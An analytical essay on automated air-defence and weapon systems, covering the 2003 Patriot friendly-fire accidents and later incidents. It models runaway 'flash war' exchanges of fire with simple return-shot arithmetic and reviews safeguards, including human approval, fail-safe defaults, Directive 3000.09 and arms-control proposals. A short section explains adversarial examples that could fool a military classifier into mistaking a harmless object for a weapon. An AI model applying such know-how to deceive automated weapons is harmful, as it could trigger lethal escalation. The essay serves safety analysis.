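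To avoid this mistake, A's software must compare B's behaviour with how a harmless drone reacts to a lock, not with how harmless drones normally fly. That requires knowing B's policy, which B's owner keeps secret. A could instead ignore whatever B does in the first few seconds after a lock, but a real attacker who learned of this rule would strike in those seconds.

Double counting can also happen within one side. If A sends its alarm to a neighbouring battery and that battery passes the track on as hostile, A may receive its own alarm back as a second report.

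### The Patriot accidents of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

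During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three accidents with friendly aircraft in less than two weeks. In the first, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004), timed the hit at 23.48 on 22 March, or 2.48 on 23 March in Kuwait, which is why accounts disagree about the date.

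The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery sent the aircraft an automatic radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the soldiers had limited information about the airspace around them.

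The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement and blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's IFF. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's programming, rules, training, procedures and isolation. The British list is more useful for preventing another accident, because narrower classification criteria might have saved the Tornado even with its IFF broken. A short delay before firing might also have saved it, since the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

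In the second accident, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, dates this to 25 March and says the missile destroyed the battery. Central Command's statement at the time, in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, is probably more reliable. It gives the date as Monday, 24 March, and mentions damage only to the radar.

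This is the closest real example of the third step in the loop. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the F-16's receiver correctly detected a radar lock, but the pilot wrongly assumed the radar was Iraqi. *Machine Failing* notes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked onto them so often. A lock was therefore weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed, but a pilot who waited for better evidence might be killed first.

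The first two accidents together show nearly every step of the loop. In one, a Patriot computer mistook an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. In the other, a Patriot radar locked onto an aircraft, which responded by firing a real anti-radiation missile. If both had happened in the same encounter, the aircraft would have fired such a missile at the battery that had mistaken it for one.

Published accounts do not describe the battery firing back at the F-16. A television reporter with the soldiers recalled that everyone thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had already taken cover from mortars and left the system on automatic, but this may be a garbled version of the reporter's story.

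The third accident killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C. Central Command dates it to 2 April. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* gives 00.45 local time on 3 April, when it was still 2 April in Washington.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could check again before any shot, but the control software stayed in automatic mode. Hawley recounts that the system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the command was effectively an order to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar and found White's aircraft instead.

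Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars close together could produce "ghost tracks" of missiles when they followed the same aircraft. Central Command found that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but its summary did not explain the misidentification. The accounts are compatible if the two radars created the ghost while following White's aircraft. In that case, the second battery's report would have looked like confirmation of the first, although both had the same cause.

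### Two in eleven, or one in 20,500?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and the F/A-18, which made up 18 per cent of the 11 total engagements. *Machine Failing* counts three in 12, or 25 per cent, because it includes the F-16, although no Patriot fired at that aircraft.

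Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. This rate and the 18 per cent are both correct. They differ because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake accounted for a large share of the shots. If Iraq had fired one missile instead of nine and Patriots had made the same two mistakes, two of the three engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

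The board said the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

### Decoys and shared tracks at sea

Warships defend themselves against radar-guided missiles partly with chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce a false radar echo. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm missiles at the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff. A few miles away, the frigate USS Jarrett was running its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at missiles by itself, in an automatic mode. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri without seriously hurting anyone. Testing each defence separately on its own ship could have missed this problem.

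Chaff probably contributed to a much worse loss in the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles towards a group of British ships, and the warships launched chaff. The usual explanation is that the chaff drew the missiles away from a warship, after which they searched again and found the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship with no decoys. Twelve men died, and Britain lost most of the helicopters on board. That explanation is based on the ships' positions and witness accounts, because nobody could recover the missiles' data.

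Unlike the Patriot accidents, this interaction was between enemies. The decoys worked as intended, as in the earlier example of a drone that turns from its target to a lorry beside a school. The Atlantic Conveyor and White's F/A-18 were probably lost for similar reasons. Each time, a missile that did not find its original target homed in on something nearby.

Computers on the same side can also confuse people by exchanging data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* describes one reconstruction in which the ship's Aegis combat system first labelled the airliner track 4474. The system then automatically changed the airliner's number to 4131, which another American ship had entered. It matched 4474 to a Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier, so when the crew asked about 4474, they received the wrong aircraft's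 data. This would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. They may instead have misread its decreasing distance from the ship as decreasing altitude.

### Incidents since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F jets over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody was seriously hurt, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many causes, some systemic. Yemen's Houthi forces had launched drones and cruise missiles at the ships earlier than the crew expected, which put extra stress on people and equipment.

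On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo durante a Operação* (2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service still listed them as friendly-fire losses in September.

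People familiar with the friendly fire incident in Kuwait told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, which has a human pilot, of shooting down the US jets. Central Command would not comment on this. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* therefore seems premature in treating the incident as a warning about automation.

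Neither case is known to involve two automated systems that provoked each other. Both accidents happened around the time of a real attack, when it is reasonable to treat an unknown track as more dangerous. If one track in 1,000 is hostile instead of one in 100,000, alarms from the classifier described above are more reliable, but about half are still false, and crews are most ready to fire at such times.

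### Unfamiliar and altered inputs

Patriot classified the Tornado by rules that people had written. Classifiers trained on examples can distinguish much more similar objects, but they have weaknesses of their own. A typical one calculates a score *s* for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of category *i* = e^(*s*_*i*) / (sum of e^*s* over all categories).

The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, even if the object belongs to none of the categories. Suppose a classifier has only three categories, missile, fighter and airliner, and an unfamiliar drone scores 5, 1 and 0 on them. The classifier gives a 98 per cent probability that the drone is a missile. This means only that the drone fits "missile" much better than the other two categories. Developers can add a test that rejects unfamiliar objects, but it will miss some of them.

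Radar makes the task harder because the same object can produce very different echoes. A tank's radar image changes when the tank turns, rotates its turret or carries extra fuel drums. An opposing system's reactions can also make it harder to classify. A drone dodging a radar lock flies in ways that may be rare in the training data, so the classifier may be least reliable just after its own side has reacted by locking on.

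An enemy can also alter an input deliberately. Suppose a classifier calculates the "missile" score by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adding the results. If someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens the others by the same amount, nobody is likely to notice. But the score rises by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5, which multiplies the odds of "missile" by about 148 if the other scores stay the same. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where an almost invisible change made a neural network label a panda as a gibbon.

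Such changes can work on real objects too. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern that made a classifier label it as a rifle from most angles. For a warning system, the turtle is more worrying than the panda because a harmless object was mistaken for a weapon. A third country could in principle use such a pattern to start a fight between two rivals, although it would need access to one side's classifier or a good imitation of it.

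### Allies and rivals

Most of the accidents above were between allies. Friendly aircraft can identify themselves, follow agreed routes and call each other by radio. Rivals usually have none of these safeguards, so an error between them would be harder to correct. But rivals also tend to have fewer encounters in which an error could happen, because they keep their distance in peacetime, while aircraft fly past allied batteries thousands of times in a campaign.

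The evidence is also skewed towards incidents between allies. The British investigators of the Tornado accident had American witness statements and credited the US Army's cooperation for much of what they learned. Rivals whose systems nearly fired on each other would be unlikely to hold a joint inquiry, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence that such encounters are rare.

The loop is most dangerous before the first shot, because in open war each side has already decided to attack. None of the accidents above began in a quiet standoff, so they are better evidence for the loop's individual steps than for the whole loop. They are also poor evidence of how repeated exchanges of fire would develop, since each ended after one side fired.

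### Did human approval stop the error?

People were involved in nearly every case, but in the Patriot accidents they mostly acted on the system's error instead of correcting it. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado approved their computer's conclusion, using little information that the computer lacked. In the F/A-18 accident, the standby rule left the final decision to an officer who didn't realise it was final. Hawley quotes a general's description of the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

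The base-rate example shows how accurately an operator would have to screen alarms. With 100 false alarms for every real one, an operator who trusts the screen completely approves them all. An operator who rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones still approves ten false alarms for each real one. If that operator rejected 99 per cent instead, only half of the approved shots would be responses to real attacks.

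Human approval can work as a safeguard if the person has time and relies on more than the alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with far more missiles. Ships' crews have also held fire after a radar locked onto them. In January 2013, according to Japan, a Chinese frigate aimed its targeting radar at a Japanese destroyer in the East China Sea. The destroyer did not fire. China denied aiming the radar at the ship.

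But people make similar mistakes without automation. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, and argues that having a human decide whether to fire will not eliminate the risk. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, adds that using force involves more than the decision to fire. The Tornado accident supports this view, because a different route, the missing IFF codes or a working link to headquarters might each have prevented it before anyone had to decide within a minute whether to fire.

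Scharre argues that a person who authorises each shot can at least stop a faulty weapon before it repeats its mistake. In 2003, people intervened only after Patriots had mistakenly shot down a second aircraft. The Air Force then barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again during the campaign. Hawley notes that getting permission often takes longer than the time available to respond to a ballistic missile, so the rule largely removed Patriot from combat, though luckily there were no more missiles to stop.

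## Could opposing weapons enter a runaway exchange of fire?

In each of the Patriot accidents of 2003, only one side fired. In a flash war, the other side's machines would fire back, the first side's would fire again, and the fighting would escalate too fast for people to stop it. The idea comes largely from stock trading. Scharre warned that weapons could interact like the trading programs in the 2010 flash crash, but with no equivalent of a stock exchange that can suspend trading. Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) applied the argument to armed drone swarms that face each other in a political crisis. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) used the name "flash war".

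The argument needs four premises to hold at once:

1. Both sides let machines return fire without a person's approval.
2. Each side's machines treat the other's return fire as a fresh attack.
3. The exchange moves too fast for supervisors.
4. Nothing else halts it.

Writers disagree about how far such an exchange could go. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes a scenario in which border patrol systems accidentally start firing on each other. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each automated response crosses another hard-coded red line until a global war kills almost everyone. That scenario requires many millions of drones controlled almost entirely by machines, which no army is close to having. The border clash is more useful to examine because the larger war would have to start with something like it.

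### Counting the return shots

Let *R* be the average number of return shots that each shot draws. One mistaken shot draws *R* replies, which draw *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

This comes to 2 shots at *R* = 0.5 and 10 at *R* = 0.9. When *R* is above 1, the exchange can grow until ammunition, range or targets run out. If the two sides react differently, the exchange can run away only if the loop gain, *R*_A × *R*_B, exceeds 1.

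The length of exchanges can vary widely around the average. If each shot has a 45 per cent chance of drawing two return shots and otherwise draws none, *R* is 0.9 and the average exchange lasts 10 shots. But 55 per cent of exchanges end with the first shot, and a few very long ones raise the average. If the chance is 60 per cent, *R* is 1.2, but two exchanges in three still die out by themselves. Two armies with dangerous rules would therefore have about a 30 per cent chance of seeing three incidents in a row die out, and might conclude that their rules were safe.

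Detection errors can raise or lower *R*. Suppose two rival batteries each detect 80 per cent of the other's shots and fire once at the launcher for each shot they detect.

| Change to the example | *R* | Average number of shots |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.8 | 5 |
| Each battery detects only half the shots | 0.5 | 2 |
| One shot in ten also creates a false track, which draws another reply | 0.9 | 10 |
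| Each side has two batteries, and both reply | 1.6 | Grows until something runs out |
| Each battery answers only every second shot it detects | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The exchange gets shorter if a sensor misses shots and longer if it reports shots that were never fired. Adding a second battery is the most dangerous change in the table, even though neither battery behaves differently than before.

A rule of proportionate response can keep an exchange going. If each side answers every shot with exactly one shot and detection is perfect, *R* is 1 and the firing continues at the same level. Matching the damage is worse if both sides overestimate it. If each believes it has suffered 25 per cent more damage than it has, every reply is 1.25 times as large as the last, and the tenth is more than nine times the size of the original attack. To calm an exchange, the rule must have each side return less than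 it received.

Limited magazines cap the number of missiles fired but don't prevent the exchange from growing. Suppose two launchers hold 16 missiles each and answer every missile with two. After one mistaken launch, they fire alternating salvos of 2, 4, 8, 11 and 6, and are then empty. *R* stays at 2 for the first three replies and falls only because the missiles run out. The exchange ends after 32 missiles, but neighbouring batteries may have classified some of them as attacks on themselves.

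### Do armies let machines fire back?

In 2016 Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that humans supervise but that can fire without waiting for approval. They mainly protect ships, bases and vehicles from missiles and rockets. An interceptor that destroys a missile hits nothing on the other side's territory, so two such defences facing each other would have an *R* close to zero. A runaway exchange requires weapons that shoot at the launcher. Altmann and Sauer note that some advanced automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire.

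Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines act without human approval only for things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". He conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to delegate authority to machines.

American targeting doctrine has since moved in that direction. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets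 by itself.

The first premise is therefore false for most weapons today, but armies are preparing for a future in which it could be true. The premise also has to hold for both sides. Altmann and Sauer accept that their mechanism would not work against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

### Reading a reply as an attack

A return shot is a real attack on the side that receives it, so a classifier that correctly labels it as an attack will keep the exchange going as surely as one that makes a mistake. The receiving battery has no information that its own side fired first, by accident.

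Programmers could supply part of that history. For example, a battery could log its own shots and, for a minute after each one, treat incoming fire as a possible reply that an officer must assess. This would not help if one unit made the mistake and another came under fire. It would also give a real attacker a minute of unanswered shots after any accident.

Altmann and Sauer list several possible triggers, including sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, and a malfunction. They argue that because rivals cannot test or train for such encounters together in advance, the interaction of two fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable and might escalate. Their argument supports unpredictability better than it supports escalation, since two swarms with an *R* of 0.3 may be impossible to predict in detail and still never fire more than a few shots.

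In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) suggests that a weapon might adopt a strategy of pre-emptive strikes its own commanders had not foreseen. He compares this to the games DeepMind's AlphaGo played against itself, which experts found utterly alien. He also doubts that experience would make such encounters safer, because lessons from encounters between two older systems may not apply to their successors. Competitive training has produced enough surprises to make an unforeseen strategy of this kind plausible. A fixed rule against firing first would prevent a pre-emptive strike but would still allow return fire.

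*Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly on nuclear stability, also argues that a state's perception of what an AI system can do will probably affect escalation as much as the system's real abilities. A swarm built only for reconnaissance may thus provoke a defence designed to stop armed drones. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that autonomous systems could give leaders nearly live information about an enemy's forces, which might give them less reason to fear the worst, though this would be less help to a battery that fires on detection.

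### Time to intervene

Critics can point out that missiles are far slower than trading programs. Suppose the two launchers above are 60 kilometres apart and their missiles fly at 900 metres a second. If each launcher waits for the other's missiles to arrive before firing back, the last salvo leaves about five and a half minutes after the first shot, which gives a supervisor with a working off switch time to use it.

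A launcher does not have to wait for an incoming missile to hit before firing back, and one that waits may be destroyed first. If each side detects the other's launches and fires back within two seconds, both launchers could be empty in ten seconds, when the first missile has covered only 9 kilometres. The speed of the exchange then depends on sensors, software and how fast the launchers can fire. The missiles' flight time affects when the damage occurs but does not limit the number of launches.

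The time available to react also depends on distance. A bullet travelling at 800 metres a second crosses the 100 metres between two drones in an eighth of a second. Altmann and Sauer write that swarms at such close range would have to react to signs of attack within a split second. They contrast this with the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War, when missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers hours, so people had time to check the warning and discover the error.

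Speed is therefore a serious problem at short range or when both sides fire as soon as they detect a launch. Long-range batteries that wait for confirmation have much more time, though waiting exposes them to the first strike.

### Cyber and electronic attack

Attacks in cyber and electronic warfare take almost no time to reach their targets, and Work was most willing to let machines act alone in these fields. Two premises of the flash war argument are therefore easier to meet there than in missile combat.

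*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites MonsterMind, a program that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, according to a 2014 disclosure by Edward Snowden. Blocking alone sends nothing back, so it adds nothing to *R*. But Snowden said that the program could also strike back without human involvement. He warned that attackers can disguise their location, so the counterattack might hit a third country. If that country also retaliated automatically, the exchange would involve three states instead of two.

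Cyberattacks can also run out of ammunition. A counterattack that relies on a software flaw stops working when the victim repairs it, and the most productive system in DARPA's 2016 contest could exploit only 15 of 82 programs. Today's systems find flaws much more easily, so they would take longer to run out. The limit doesn't apply to attacks that flood a network with traffic, because they don't need a flaw.

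Jamming usually does less damage than a missile, and its effects often end when the signal stops. But it could lead to more damage if the other side's missile batteries treat it as preparation for an attack.

### What would end the exchange?

Scharre reports that more than 1,000 "circuit breakers", which automatically pause trading on stock exchanges, tripped on one day in August 2015. This suggests that sudden price swings continued after 2010 and that regulators could contain them. But he writes that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'".

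Even without an arbiter, other safeguards could stop the firing. Lewis argues that many fears about autonomous weapons ignore how armies use them. Planning, rules of engagement and the approval of targets restrict force long before anyone fires. In Afghanistan, commanders reduced civilian casualties partly by making decisions earlier, for example by placing snipers in advance so that troops needed artillery less. On a tense border, commanders could similarly decide beforehand to keep automatic modes off whenever the other side's launchers are in range.

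This is a good objection to scenarios in which two governments switch on their swarms and leave them alone. But commanders in Afghanistan made their changes in response to repeated accidents, and there is no such experience to draw on when two new systems first meet. Lewis also concedes that when machines work out of contact, there are fewer chances to correct misunderstandings, which raises the risk of "inadvertent actions leading to escalation between States".

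Nobody has documented a flash war, and Leys acknowledges the lack of historical data on autonomous weapons. This record offers little reassurance because automatic counterfire systems have probably rarely confronted each other. Even 30 encounters without a runaway exchange would be consistent with a risk of nearly 10 per cent in each one. The civilian cases that Altmann and Sauer cite, the $23 million book and the flash crash, show that automated loops can run away, but not how likely this is for weapons, which are limited by ammunition, range and commanders.

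A short exchange could also lead to a longer war after the machines have stopped. The 32 missiles might be gone within seconds, and the two governments would then have to decide how to respond to the deaths. RAND (2020) warned that AI-enabled autonomous weapons would probably raise the risk of escalation in a confrontation between the United States and Russia. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* adds that a country that fears losing quickly might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons. In these scenarios, the runaway exchange starts the crisis, and people make the later decisions that lead to a wider war.

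### Brakes that one side can apply

As in Richardson's arms race, one side acting alone can sometimes bring the loop gain below 1, for instance by cutting its own *R* from 1.2 to 0.8 while its rival's stays at 1.2. The rival gets the same protection from a runaway exchange without giving anything up, so each side is inclined to wait for the other to act. The rival can also cancel the benefit by firing more shots in reply.

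Requiring human approval for each shot removes the first premise, that machines return fire without permission. In the example with an *R* of 1.2 on both sides, an operator could prevent a runaway by stopping a third of one side's replies. But the operator has to make a real judgement, and the Patriot crews often just accepted the computer's. The main drawback is delay, and Leys notes that waiting for a crew member's approval could be fatal to a ship under missile attack. If only one side adopted this rule, it would also lose the use of some weapons whenever the enemy jammed its communications.

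A commander can instead let a weapon fire by itself but limit the area, the time or the number of engagements. Such limits can halt a runaway exchange. In the duel between the two launchers, the side that made the mistake might allow only four return shots before an officer must renew permission. The salvos would then be 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the exchange would pause at 15 missiles instead of 32. But an enemy who learned of the limit could use it up with two cheap decoys and then attack. The enemy could also get around limits on area or time by staying just outside the permitted zone or waiting until the weapon switches itself off.

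Hold-fire defaults cover the moment when a weapon loses contact with its operators. Scharre distinguishes three possible rules for uncrewed vehicles:

- Under a "fail-safe" rule, the vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself with jamming or other non-lethal means.
- Under a "fail-dangerous" rule, it may also use limited, proportionate lethal force in self-defence.
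- Under a "fail-deadly" rule, it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

The fail-safe rule keeps the first premise false even when communications fail. Scharre thinks a limited fail-dangerous rule might be justified, but a flash war requires such a rule. If two opposing vehicles have lost communications and each defends itself with lethal force, they will be attacking each other. If only one side adopted the fail-safe rule, it would lose more vehicles, because its enemy could jam them and then shoot at them with little risk. Losing a vehicle with no crew is easier to accept than losing a crewed ship, although the vehicle may have been protecting people.

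### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets the American rules for autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires developers and commanders to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An engagement is unintended if it uses force against targets that the operators did not mean to attack. A weapon has to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Developers also have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures.

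These rules mainly address the risks that a weapon will misread the other side and that nothing will halt the resulting exchange. Better testing should prevent some mistaken first shots, and the limits on time and area should shorten any exchange that follows. The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on occupied bases and vehicles, and these are the systems most likely to run in automatic mode.

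The focus on unintended engagements doesn't fully cover runaway exchanges, in which perhaps only the first shot is unintended. Every later shot hits an opponent who really is firing and whom the operators have authorised the weapon to hit. A battery could therefore follow its commander's instructions perfectly and still help to use up both sides' ammunition. To cover this case, testers would have to guess how a rival's weapons respond to return fire, because they don't have the rival's software.

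By applying this brake alone, the United States accepts slower development, more testing and less freedom for its weapons in battle. There is pressure to reduce such delays. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster for intelligence and combat. The scope of the rules is also uncertain if nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) contends.

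### Signals and agreements between rivals

Rivals could agree on a signal that means "we fired by mistake and have stopped". This would weaken two premises, because the other side would have a reason not to treat the shot as the start of an attack, and both sides would have a way to halt. If the signal prevented half of all replies on each side, an *R* of 1.6 would fall to 0.8.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It would create a forum where countries share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning. That could help engineers write better rules in advance, but a ten-second exchange of fire is too short for officials to interrupt and could be stopped only by a signal that machines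 recognise.

Enemies would find it hard to trust each other's stop signals. Scharre recalls that in 1983 the Soviet Union could have used its hotline to ask whether the Americans had launched missiles, but the Americans would have denied it even if they had. If only one side obeyed a stop signal, its enemy could attack, send the signal and attack again while that side held its fire. Limiting the pause to a few seconds would reduce the benefit of cheating, as would a rule that a side loses the right to a pause after one false signal.

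Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement that would limit or prevent encounters between swarms and keep swarms away from nuclear weapons. Keeping swarms apart would slow any exchange of fire and leave fewer chances for one swarm to misread another. Altmann and Sauer doubt that countries with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability, and they prefer a binding ban. But a ban is hard to verify when a remotely controlled weapon may differ from an autonomous one by a single software setting. They suggest sealed recorders that log all sensor and control data, so that inspectors could investigate a suspected violation. These records could discourage cheating, but inspectors would only read them after the shooting had happened.

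A treaty that required human control on both sides would remove much of the disadvantage of adopting such control alone. The draft that government experts prepared for the UN weapons convention's review conference in November 2026 covers human control before and during deployment, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol in their two further years of work, as Anews reported. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of these three opponents can block a binding rule on human approval in 2028 as well.
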